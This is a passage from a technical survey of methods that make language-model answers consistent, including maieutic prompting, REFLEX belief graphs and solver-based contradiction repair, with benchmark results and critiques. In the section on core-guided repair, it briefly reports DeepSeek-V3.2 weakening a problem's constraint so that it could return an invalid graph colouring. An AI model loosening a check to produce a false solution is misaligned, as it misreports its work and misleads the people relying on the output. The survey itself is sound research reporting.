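### Turning explanations into clauses

Every explanation at the end of a branch becomes a one-literal clause, *E* if the model accepts it and ¬*E* if the model rejects it. The weight of the clause depends on how differently the model treats the statement and its negation:

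$$w_E=\frac{p(\text{True}\mid E)-p(\text{True}\mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True}\mid E)+p(\text{True}\mid \neg E)}$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 for the statement and 0.10 for its negation, the weight is 0.80. With 0.55 and 0.45, the weight is only 0.10, so a statement that barely passes the integrity test has little influence. For a statement the model rejects, the formula gives a negative number, but the clause is then ¬*E*, so the sensible weight is the absolute value.

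A second type of clause links each explanation to the statement it explains. An explanation written after "True, because" implies the statement, and one written after "False, because" implies its negation. The weight compares how likely the model is to write the explanation *E* for a statement *Q* under the answer it was given, *A*, and under the opposite answer, ¬*A*:

$$w_{E,Q,A}=\frac{p(E\mid Q,A)}{p(E\mid Q,A)+p(E\mid Q,\neg A)}$$

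Take the paper's example, "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", which the model rejects because "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". Let *q* stand for the claim and *e* for the explanation. To give the solver a conflict, suppose the model also wrote, after "True, because", that Captain Kirk commands a starship, represented by *s*. With invented weights, the clauses are:

| Clause | Meaning | Weight |
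|---|---|---|
| *e* | Kirk is a character in Star Trek | 0.80 |
| ¬*e* ∨ ¬*q* | If he is, he is not part of Star Wars | 0.75 |
| *s* | Kirk commands a starship | 0.60 |
| ¬*s* ∨ *q* | If he does, he is part of Star Wars | 0.55 |

If the solver rejects the claim, it loses the least weight by breaking the last clause, which has a weight of 0.55. If it accepts the claim, it must break one of the first two clauses and lose at least 0.75. It therefore answers "false", while still accepting that Kirk commands a starship. If the last clause had a weight of 0.70, the answer would be the same, but the solver would reject the true statement about the starship, because that would lose less weight than breaking the last clause.

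The claim itself has no belief clause, so the answer depends entirely on the explanations, whereas BeliefBank and ConCoRD give the model's direct answer a weight. This makes the links especially important, but the likelihood-based weight measures them poorly. An explanation that the model is equally likely to write for either answer has no bearing on the choice, yet its link still gets a weight of 0.5. Even if the model were more likely to write it for the opposite answer, the clause would still link it to the original answer, with a smaller weight.

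### Using entailment clauses instead

The prompt can also lead the system to count an explanation toward the wrong side. In the west-coast illustration, the model had to explain why "You cannot reach the east coast by going west" is true, but it wrote that you can reach the east coast by travelling around the world. The system would record this explanation as support for the statement it contradicts.

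In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood-based links with an entailment model. The model compares every ordered pair of statements in the tree, up to 342 pairs for a tree with 18 explanations and the original claim, and the system adds a clause for each entailment or contradiction. These clauses can connect explanations on different branches, which the likelihood-based links can't do. On Com2Sense, one of the test sets, accuracy is 72.5% with these clauses and 65.6% with the likelihood-based links.

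The entailment model can also find that a claim implies an explanation. For example, "War cannot have a tie" implies that every war has a victor and a loser, so rejecting that explanation is a reason to reject the claim. The likelihood-based links run only from explanations to what they explain, so with those links alone, refuting every explanation that supports a claim would provide no evidence against it.

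Each entailment clause has weight 1, which worked better than using the entailment model's probability. In the paper's war example, the model's belief in an explanation against the claim has weight 0.92. Its belief that "There can be cases where the loser is not clear", which contradicts the explanation for the claim, has weight 0.98. The solver can satisfy all the clauses shown by rejecting both the claim and the explanation for it. Accepting the claim would leave clauses with a total weight of at least 0.92 unsatisfied.

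Because a belief's weight can't exceed 1, no single belief can outweigh an entailment clause. This can lead the solver to reject true statements. In a larger tree for the same claim, it rejected "In order for one side to win a war, the other side must lose", probably because the system had linked it to the claim. The statement is true, but it doesn't show that every war has a winner.

### Accuracy on true/false questions

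Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) on three sets of true/false questions. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense, while CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things, as in "Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick?" Every prompting method used the same six worked examples. In generated knowledge prompting, the model writes relevant facts before it answers. The table shows percent accuracy on the development sets and on CREAK's contrast set, which pairs similar statements with opposite answers.

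| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK | CREAK contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 20%" matches the method's lead over chain of thought on CREAK. Its lead over the best other prompting method is smaller, at about 9 to 11 points on all three datasets. Jung and colleagues chose the settings for all methods on the development sets, which could inflate these scores, but the method did about as well on the test sets, with 75.0% on Com2Sense, 68.3% on CSQA 2.0 and 85.3% on CREAK.

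Self-consistency and generated knowledge each used 20 explanations, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither had an entailment model. The paper calls maieutic prompting "fully unsupervised", which is true in that it needs no training on the benchmarks. But the entailment model in the main experiments was trained on labelled sentence pairs.

The results changed little with the choice of worked examples. On Com2Sense, maieutic prompting averaged 72.3% over three sets of examples and 71.7% over five orderings of one set. None of the other three methods in that test averaged above 62%.

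According to the paper, maieutic prompting's lead widens on paired statements with opposite answers. This holds against models trained on the benchmarks. T5-11B, a trained model with 11 billion parameters, scored 89.5% on CREAK's development set but 75.2% on the contrast set of paired statements, below maieutic prompting's 77.4%. But the lead over generated knowledge shrank slightly, from 9.8 points to 9.2.

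Com2Sense's test set also has a pairwise score, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Maieutic prompting scored 68.7%, compared with 51.3% for UnifiedQA-3B, the best trained model with a reported score. The paper gives no pairwise score for other prompting methods.

These scores also help separate consistency from accuracy. The two statements in a pair have opposite answers, so a system that gets exactly one right has given both the same label. Together with the ordinary accuracies of 75.0% for maieutic prompting and 71.3% for UnifiedQA-3B, the pairwise scores imply that maieutic prompting did this in about 13% of pairs and UnifiedQA-3B in about 40%. Maieutic prompting was much more consistent, but partly because it got both statements wrong more often, in about 19% of pairs compared with about 9% for UnifiedQA-3B.

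Some inconsistency remains because the method builds a separate tree for each statement, and two unconnected trees can lead to incompatible answers. Jung and colleagues suggest connecting trees as future work, since explanations generated for one statement could serve as evidence for another.

### Depth and two-sided explanations

With one level of explanations, maieutic prompting scored 61.3% on Com2Sense, no better than chain of thought. A second level raised the score to 72.5%, and a third made almost no difference (72.4%). At one level, the system has to discard every explanation that fails the integrity test. The second level lets it look for statements on which the model is more consistent and use them to judge the failed explanation.

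A two-level tree also contains more explanations, so depth may not account for the whole gain. Still, self-consistency used 20 explanations without a second level and reached 61.4%, which suggests that quantity alone isn't enough. Accuracy also rose with the number of first-level explanations per answer, from 62.4% with one to 66.5% with two and 72.5% with three, but was 72.1% with ten. Jung and colleagues attribute the plateaus to explanations that drift off topic as the tree gets deeper and repeat one another as it gets wider.

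Having the model argue for both answers made a smaller difference. When it wrote explanations without being given an answer, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4%. That is still well above the 61.8% for generated knowledge, so most of the advantage over other prompting methods doesn't depend on the "true, because" and "false, because" prompts.

### Whether the accepted explanations are true

The solver also assigns a truth value to each explanation, so a person can see which statements supported the answer. Six language-processing researchers rated the accepted explanations for 100 CSQA 2.0 questions, half of which the system had answered correctly. They judged all the accepted explanations factual in about 65% of ratings for correct answers and 42% for wrong ones, so even correct answers often relied partly on a statement that wasn't factual.

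True explanations can accompany a wrong answer because the link between them is mistaken or because the answer key is debatable. Jung and colleagues say that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer. For example, the answer key marks the claim "In football, the top division almost always contains the same clubs" as true, but the system rejected it after accepting that many teams get relegated and many change divisions from one year to the next. Whether those explanations refute the claim depends on what "almost always" means.

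### Newer models

GPT-3 was much weaker than current models and contradicted itself often, so the method had a lot to repair. *Recursive-Reasoning*, a personal software project by Majhi, reimplemented the method with FLAN-T5, a smaller open model. The best configurations reached 70.3% on Com2Sense and 84.0% on CREAK, close to the GPT-3 results. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the best score was 52.0%, barely above chance, compared with 60.7% for GPT-3. Majhi doesn't report how FLAN-T5 does on these questions without the tree, so the results don't show whether the method improved its answers.

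Neither set of experiments includes a reasoning model, so they don't show whether the advantage persists with such models, though it would probably be smaller. In Gu and Chen's tests, o4-mini nearly always answered every version of a question correctly, which suggests far fewer of its explanations would fail the integrity test. The tree would then rarely need a second level, which is where GPT-3 gained most. A reasoning model can also consider arguments for both answers before it responds, without a separate program to prompt for them.

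For some current models, the integrity test might also be less reliable on statements that already contain a negation than on the simple statements in these examples. Adding "It is wrong to say that" to "War cannot have a tie" produces a nested negation, which often made GPT-5.4 inconsistent in the same tests. A model could understand the original statement and still fail the test because it misread the negated version.

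## Building a graph of beliefs and rules the model accepts

REFLEX builds a belief graph, a network of statements and rules. For each possible answer to a question, the base model generates premises that together should imply it. The system then prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows, and repeats the process for the premises themselves. A MaxSAT solver revises the resulting graph. Maieutic prompting also generates explanations for an answer, but it doesn't have the base model judge whether the answer follows from them.

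### Rules with several premises

A rule in REFLEX can have more than one premise. For example, "a sparrow is a bird" and "birds have feet" together entail "a sparrow has feet", which gives a clause of the form ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q* ∨ *r*. Unlike in ConCoRD, "birds have feet" is a separate statement, which the base model can label false. If it does, the rule no longer applies, and the model can also label "a sparrow has feet" false without inconsistency.

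REFLEX builds these rules with three operations, which it takes from an earlier system that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) described in *Entailer*. Their paper illustrates them with a paperclip:

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generate premises | "A paperclip is made of metal" | "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal" |
| Judge a statement | "A paperclip is made of steel" | 0.995 that it is true |
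| Judge a rule | The two premises and the conclusion | 0.998 that the conclusion follows |

Tafjord and colleagues trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to perform all three. The training data came from EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with step-by-step reasoning, and from crowdworkers' judgments of 3,673 proofs of wrong answers. REFLEX uses the trained model as its frozen base model.

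Entailer scores a chain of reasoning by multiplying the scores of its premises and rules, then picks the option with the best score. A statement's score is the higher of the model's direct confidence in it and the score of its proof, so further reasoning can raise the score but never lower it. Tafjord and colleagues note that the model sometimes accepts contradictory statements, which Entailer doesn't handle. REFLEX puts the reasons for and against every option into one graph, so that evidence for one statement can count against another.

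### Growing the graph

In an example from Kassner and colleagues, the model must choose whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it even colder. The system first turns each option into a hypothesis, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle". For this hypothesis, the model generates the premises "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "Melting will result in a puddle". It then generates premises for those premises, and so on to a maximum depth of five.

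A small separate network also writes the negation of each statement, here "Heating ice will not leave a puddle". Two soft clauses link the pair and favour assignments in which exactly one of them is true. The model generates premises for the negation too, so the graph contains arguments for and against each option. The system ignores the link if the model's scores for a statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less, because the model is too uncertain about the pair.

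The last set of constraints covers the answer options. A hard clause requires at least one option to be true, and soft clauses penalize accepting two. The penalties are soft because some questions have several valid answers and the task is to choose the best one.

The graphs average about 80 constraints per question. They typically have about 350 nodes according to the paper's main text, but about 600 according to its appendix. The solver takes less than a millisecond, but each call to the model takes about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues estimate about ten seconds per question if all the calls at each depth run in parallel. They estimate several minutes if the calls run one after another, although 600 two-second calls would take 20 minutes.

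### Repairing the answer about ice

The base model accepts that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these premises imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet it rejects both that conclusion and its negation.

REFLEX's penalties are rescaled confidences, because the model's raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. With the published settings, a raw confidence *c* becomes

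$$\text{penalty}_{\text{belief}} = e^{\,9(c-1)} \qquad\qquad \text{penalty}_{\text{rule}} = 1.02\,e^{\,36(c-1)}$$

The penalty for a rule falls much faster as confidence drops:

| Raw confidence | Penalty for reversing a belief | Penalty for breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

A rule that the model accepts with a confidence of 0.90 therefore has almost no influence. This gives some protection against bad rules, provided the model scores them lower. Links between statements and their negations have a fixed penalty of 1.10, so the solver will reverse any single belief before it breaks one of these links. REFLEX also reduces the weight of rules at the edge of the graph, where the premises have no support of their own.

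Suppose, with invented confidences, that the model accepts that heating melts ice (0.98) and that melting results in a puddle (0.95). It denies "heating ice will leave a puddle" with a confidence of 0.60 and the negation with 0.95, and it accepts the rule with 0.99. The main choices for this part of the graph, leaving out the reduction at the edge and the other two options, are:

| Choice | What it goes against | Total penalty |
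|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | The rule and the negation link | 0.71 + 1.10 = 1.81 |
| Accept the puddle | The model's denial of the puddle | 0.03 |
| Accept "no puddle" | The model's denial of "no puddle", and the rule | 0.64 + 0.71 = 1.35 |
| Accept "no puddle" and deny that melting results in a puddle | Two beliefs | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The solver accepts the statement about the puddle, which resolves both conflicts. In the paper's version of the example, the solver makes the same change, and the system gives the correct answer.

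A repair can also correct a belief behind the answer without changing the answer itself. In another of the paper's examples, the model correctly said that a glass marble does not float, but other beliefs it held implied the opposite. The solver reversed the weakest of these, which was false. Sometimes the solution with the lowest penalty violates a rule. REFLEX then discards every rule that conflicts with the revised beliefs, so the remaining graph is always consistent.

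### Consistency and accuracy

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on 339 science questions from EntailmentBank, 500 science questions from OBQA, and 784 questions from QuaRTz about how one quantity affects another. As a baseline, the base model alone scored each option and chose the one it was most confident was true. Results are percentages.

| Dataset | Consistency, base model | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, REFLEX |
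|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed, with about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz.

The consistency score is the usual 1 − τ, but the rules come from the base model rather than a hand-written list. A broken rule therefore shows a conflict among the model's own judgments, which BeliefBank's score couldn't show. The score's rise after repair is expected because the solver optimises for the same rules that the score counts. The scores after repair must include rules that the solver left broken, because discarding those first would always give 100%.

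The score also covers only one question's graph. REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so it could accept a statement while answering one question and deny it while answering the next. Kassner and colleagues suggest, as future work, keeping one graph across questions.

Kassner and colleagues describe the tests as zero-shot, meaning the system uses no training examples from the datasets it is tested on. That description fits OBQA and QuaRTz better than EntailmentBank, because the base model had learned from EntailmentBank's 1,313 training questions. They also tuned REFLEX's settings on EntailmentBank's development questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%. Most of this 3.2-point gain disappeared on the test questions.

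An ablation tested which constraints matter by removing each type in turn before running the solver, then measuring consistency on the full graph. The base model alone scored 87.5% consistency on the development questions.

| Constraints given to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All | 96.1 |
| Without the rules from premises to conclusions | 93.8 |
| Without the links between statements and negations | 90.4 |
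| Without the constraints on answer options | 95.8 |

The negation links contribute most. Removing them eliminates 5.7 of the 8.6 points gained, whereas removing the rules from premises to conclusions eliminates only 2.3. Much of the improvement thus comes from simply making the model give opposite labels to a statement and its negation. The experiment doesn't measure how each type of constraint affects accuracy.

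### What the graph explains

Kassner and colleagues call the repaired graph a faithful explanation of the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) gives a common definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Whether REFLEX meets this definition depends on whose prediction the graph is meant to explain.

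The claim is reasonable for the system as a whole, because the solver sets the truth values and the system reads its answer from them. If it answers "puddle", the statements about melting and the rule that connects them contributed to that result. However, the smaller graph omits the discarded rules, so someone who wants to know why another option lost may also need the original graph and its penalties.

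The graph doesn't explain how the base model computes its judgments, and Kassner and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. The model might accept "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" because it has often seen similar sentences, without using the premises it later generates to support the statement. Asking the model whether it accepts a premise can't settle this, because the answer is only another output. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* makes the same criticism of existing faithfulness tests, arguing that they measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other.

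The original graph can still show that an explanation doesn't match the model's answer. In the ice example, the model accepted a complete argument for the puddle but denied its conclusion. If it had presented that argument as its reasoning, the explanation would have been misleading.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For REFLEX, one could show people the graph about ice and ask them to predict the answer for heated butter, then compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the original answer. The test would have to specify whether people are predicting the base model's answer or the whole system's, since the two can differ. Kassner and colleagues didn't conduct a user study.

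Even a graph that faithfully represents what the language model accepts can contain false statements or bad rules, because the model produces nearly everything in it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a solver's verdict is correct from whether the model gave the solver the right formula.

### How precise the rules are

The University of Rochester course slides *Summary of “Language Models with Rationality” (REFLEX system)* (2023) praise the gain in consistency but argue that the generated statements are too imprecise for reliable reasoning. For example, "dogs are mammals" and "dogs are barking" have the same form, but the first is about all dogs and the second is about some dogs. "Heating ice will leave a puddle" holds for frozen water on a level surface, but not for dry ice or for ice cubes in a drink. The slides also cite a bad rule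 from the REFLEX paper: if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

Imprecision does more damage once a solver applies the rules in both directions. Tafjord and colleagues describe Entailer concluding that seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. Both premises are reasonable, but strawberries are an exception. Suppose the model rightly denies the conclusion (0.99) and accepts the rule (0.99), the premise about fruits (0.93) and the premise that a strawberry is a fruit (0.98). Under REFLEX's formulas, the penalty is 0.53 for denying that seeds are often found inside fruits, 0.71 for breaking the rule, and higher for accepting the conclusion or denying that a strawberry is a fruit. If nothing else in the graph supports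 the premise about fruits, the solver rejects it, although it is true.

The size of the problem depends on how strictly one judges the rules. Six people from Tafjord and colleagues' institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs for 100 correctly answered questions with Macaw's explanations. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in 34% of Macaw's explanations and over 70% of Entailer's proofs.

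Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter standard in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*. They rated about 1,000 sets of premises on a five-point scale, with detailed conditions for each score, and only 27% reached the 4 points they required for a sufficient argument. In 49%, at least one premise was irrelevant. One set was meant to support the claim that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that the canyon has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. The set scored 2 because they don't establish that erosion caused the widening.

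That 27% isn't an estimate for REFLEX's rules, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the premises, and some were written to support wrong answers, so those arguments should often fail. A more relevant measure is how well REFLEX's base model, which comes from Entailer, recognises a sufficient argument. It scored 48 on science questions and 38 on questions about Wikipedia articles, on a scale from 0 to 100 that favours precision over recall. GPT-4 scored 59 and 53 with the detailed instructions. REFLEX gives weight only to rules that the model accepts with high confidence. This might exclude many bad rules, but Weir and colleagues didn't test that cutoff.

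Human judgments of entailment are also unreliable without detailed instructions. In Tafjord and colleagues' data, two annotators gave the same label 70% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the detailed scale. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that defining entailment as what a person would typically infer is imprecise and adds noise to the training data.

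Two other criticisms in the slides are that REFLEX relies on exactly one option being correct and that it doesn't attempt open-ended reasoning. The first is somewhat overstated, since REFLEX can accept two options at a penalty, and removing the constraints on options lowered consistency by only 0.3 points. REFLEX does need a list of candidate answers. Kassner and colleagues suggest generating candidates for open-ended questions, but they tested only multiple-choice ones.

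They concede that ambiguous statements, missing rules and false beliefs cause errors, and they propose adding the question's context to each statement. "Heating ice will leave a puddle" could then specify what kind of ice and where it is. They tested only the T5-based model and acknowledge that the design still needs testing with larger models. A stronger model might write more precise premises, but each added qualification makes a statement less likely to match others in the graph, and the solver can find conflicts only between statements connected by a rule or a negation link.

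## Translating answers into formal logic and repairing contradictions

REFLEX's rules are ordinary sentences, so whether a conclusion follows from them depends on how strictly one reads them. Questions about a timetable or an access policy leave less room for interpretation because the document states the rules. A program can translate those rules and the model's answers into formulas. A solver can then prove whether the answers are compatible with the rules, without estimating how sentences are related.

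In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan apply this approach to bundles of questions about a case file, a set of premises written in ordinary language.

### Answers as commitments

The base model labels each statement ENTAILED if the premises prove it, CONTRADICTED if they refute it, and UNKNOWN if they do neither. The system then prompts the model to turn its answer into a formula, called a commitment. ENTAILED gives the statement itself, CONTRADICTED gives its negation, and UNKNOWN gives no formula. After *t* answers, the accumulated set is

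$$B_t = \phi(P) \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$$

where φ(*P*) is the formal version of the premises and ψᵢ is the commitment from answer *i*. After each answer, a solver checks whether everything in *B*ₜ can be true together. A SAT solver does this for true-or-false variables. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), such as Z3, also handles numbers and can therefore reason about times. All the constraints are hard, and the model's confidence plays no part.

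If a new answer makes the set unsatisfiable, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of answers that can't all hold given the premises. The system shows the model this core and asks for a repair. The model can change its latest label, weaken the formula or withdraw earlier answers in the core, and the solver must confirm that the result is satisfiable. The system prefers repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers, then those that keep the latest label, then those with the simplest formula. After two failed attempts, it sets the latest answer to UNKNOWN.

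### A timetable with three questions

Suppose meetings A, B and C each need the same room for an hour, at 9, 10 or 11. No two can share a slot, A must come before B, and C cannot be at 11. The only possible orders are A-C-B and C-A-B.

| Statement | Model's label | Commitment | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is at 9 | ENTAILED | A = 9 | UNKNOWN |
| B is at 11 | ENTAILED | B = 11 | ENTAILED |
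| C is at 10 | CONTRADICTED | C ≠ 10 | UNKNOWN |

The first two answers fit the timetable A, C, B. The third makes the set unsatisfiable, because C would have no slot left.

One way to find the core is to remove each answer in turn and test the rest. Without the answer about B, the conflict remains because A occupies 9, the premises exclude 11 for C, and the third answer excludes 10. So the answer about B is not part of the core. Removing either of the other two answers makes a timetable possible, so both belong to the core.

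Changing the third label to ENTAILED or UNKNOWN would resolve the conflict without withdrawing an earlier answer. The system's preference for simple formulas favours UNKNOWN, which has no formula. That corrects the third answer, but the first is still wrong, since A could also be at 10. The solver accepts the set anyway because one timetable satisfies it.

The core contains enough information to correct both errors. If the premises are consistent and the translation is right, a correct ENTAILED or CONTRADICTED answer follows from the premises, so removing it never resolves a conflict. A minimal core contains only answers needed for the conflict, so every answer in it is wrong. If the core contains one answer, that answer contradicts the premises and the opposite label is correct. If it contains several, each is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them, so all of them should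 be UNKNOWN.

This differs greatly from the sparrow example, where logic couldn't identify the wrong answer. It also makes preferring the smallest repair questionable here. When two beliefs about the world conflict, it makes sense to keep one because it may well be true. But ENTAILED means that the premises prove a statement, and they prove neither statement in this core.

The solver could determine the labels without the model's answers. If the premises contradict a statement's negation, the statement is ENTAILED. If they contradict the statement itself, it is CONTRADICTED. Otherwise it is UNKNOWN. Salla and colleagues don't test this, and they don't make clear whether their system translates the premises itself or uses the formal versions supplied with the benchmark.

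### Measures for a whole set

They introduce four measures for a set of answers:

| Measure | Definition | Timetable before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Set consistency | Share of bundles whose final set is satisfiable | 0 |
| Prefix consistency | Average share of steps at which the set so far is satisfiable | 2/3 |
| Contradiction density | Share of steps at which a satisfiable set becomes unsatisfiable | 1/3 |
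| Revision cost | Average number of commitments that must change to restore satisfiability | 1 |

None of these measures compares the answers with an answer key. A system that always answers UNKNOWN makes no commitments, so it gets a perfect score on all four whenever the premises are consistent.

In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether a set of premises proves a hypothesis, and whether it proves the negation. Qwen2.5-3B had almost no contradictions, but it reached a definite answer in only 7.4% of 204 examples. TinyLlama reached one in 79.4%, but violated consistency to some degree in every example. Ranking the models by consistency alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, even though it rarely reaches a definite answer.

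### Consistency, accuracy and running time

Salla and colleagues' benchmark has 390 case files and 2,450 bundles of about five questions each. The four domains are relations between entities (120 cases), time (100), policies and rules (80), and cases with too little information for a unique answer (90). The table compares direct answers with the full method. "Sampling" is self-consistency decoding with 20 samples per question, and running time is relative to direct answers.

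| Model | Set consistency, direct | Set consistency, repaired | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, repaired | Running time, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
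| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

The paper's headline result is for DeepSeek-R1 alone, where repair raised set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94. The average across all five models rose from 0.52 to 0.91. Sampling was one point more accurate than repair on every model, but it took 2.55 to 2.75 times as long as answering directly and raised set consistency to at most 0.63.

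Chain-of-thought prompting produces much of the same accuracy gain, since the repaired answers beat it by only one point on each model. The paper also lists a baseline that shows the model its earlier answers, but the results table omits it. That comparison would have shown how much the solver adds to simple feedback.

Most of the consistency gain comes from detecting conflicts. Checking each answer and falling back to UNKNOWN when there was a conflict raised average set consistency from 0.52 to 0.84. Asking the model for a new label instead gave 0.88 without showing it the core and 0.91 with the core shown. Preventing the model from withdrawing earlier answers lowered the score only to 0.89.

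After repair, DeepSeek-R1 still gets 15% of the labels wrong, or about three wrong answers for every four bundles, so many of the consistent bundles must contain errors.

### Problems with the evaluation

The method repairs answers using the same kind of formulas and solver check that the evaluation uses to measure consistency, so a large gain is expected. The check-only version should score almost 1.0, because it replaces every conflicting answer with UNKNOWN, which can't conflict with anything. It scores 0.84, and Salla and colleagues don't explain why. Accuracy is a more independent test, because it compares the answers with labels from three annotators.

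The paper says that solvers verified all the labels, but it describes solver checks on only 50 cases, or 13% of the benchmark. The solver results agreed with the annotators in all 50. For the other 340, the paper relies on agreement between the annotators, which was good, at 0.82 after correction for chance.

The reported UNKNOWN rates are also hard to reconcile with the method. In a second test of Qwen2.5-72B, the check-only version raised set consistency from 0.58 to 0.88, while the share of UNKNOWN answers stayed at 17%. If 30% of bundles became consistent because at least one answer changed to UNKNOWN, the share of UNKNOWN answers should have risen by about 6 points.

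This second test is supposed to extend the results to eight open-weight models, but its table covers only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B, which were already among the five. The paper doesn't explain why their baselines differ from those in the first test. DeepSeek-R1's direct accuracy, for example, is 0.68 instead of 0.80. For the other three models, the paper reports only that consistency after repair was between 0.88 and 0.97 across all eight.

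### When the core helps the model

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, isolates the effect of showing a model the core. The model translates problems such as seating plans and graph colouring into logic programs for a solver. When a program has no solution, either the translation is wrong or the problem is impossible. One version reports only that the solver found no solution. The other lists a minimal core and asks the model to correct any constraint that misstates the problem, or to leave the program unchanged if all of them are right.

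One test problem is to colour four regions that all border one another using three colours, with neighbours coloured differently, which is impossible. When the feedback was only that no solution existed, DeepSeek-V3.2 weakened the rule that neighbours must differ and returned an invalid colouring. When the feedback also included that rule as the core (the set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied), the model kept the rule, and the system correctly reported that the problem was impossible. Across 14 impossible problems, the model produced false solutions for 11 without the core and for one with it.

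The core may mainly prevent false solutions that the repair loop itself introduces, because DeepSeek-V3.2 produced none when asked directly. Gemma 4, the stronger of the two models, produced no false solutions with either kind of feedback. It solved 98.7% of the 77 problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 89.6% with core-guided repair, which did worse only on scheduling problems that the model translated badly.

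*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) uses similar feedback when a model extracts relations from documents. If the model reports that one person is another's spouse but omits the reverse, a program returns the violated rule with the two names filled in. The model can revise its output for up to three rounds. The program then adds any relations that the rules still require and resolves the remaining conflicts.

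### Asking about a statement and its negation

*Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes CGD-PD, a method that works without a solver. It uses the fact that a hypothesis *H* and its negation ¬*H* must either have opposite truth values or both be unknown.

The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model to label *H* and ¬*H* separately as true, false or unknown.
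2. If the labels are definite and opposite, return the label for *H*.
3. If either label is unknown, ask that question again, with an instruction to answer "unknown" only if the premises leave it open. If only one label is then definite, infer the other from it.
4. If both are still unknown, ask two yes/no questions: do the premises prove *H*, and do they prove ¬*H*? Return true or false if exactly one answer is yes, and otherwise return unknown.
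5. If both labels are definite but incompatible, show them to the model and ask it for a final label.

The model answers the yes/no questions in step 4 using its own judgment. Despite the name, there is no formal proof. Two "no" answers are correct when the premises are inconclusive.

Many of the errors the method targets are unnecessary "unknown" answers, like those GPT-5.4 gave at high reasoning effort in Gu and Chen's tests.

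Huang and colleagues tested CGD-PD on 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of short stories with premises and hypotheses in first-order logic. The models received the formulas rather than the ordinary sentences. All figures except the number of calls are percentages.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Answers of "unknown" | "Unknown" when the correct label is definite | Calls per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
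| GPT-5.2, one call | 63.7 | 57.4 | 41.5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, CGD-PD | 68.1 | 53.9 | 36.3 | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 42.2 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CGD-PD | 49.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 4.91 |

The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain is 1.5 to 7.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 to 10.3 for Claude. The method changed 15 of GPT-5.2's answers, for a net gain of 9 correct ones, and 34 of Claude's, for a net gain of 14. Some of Claude's new definite answers were wrong because the premises did not settle the question.

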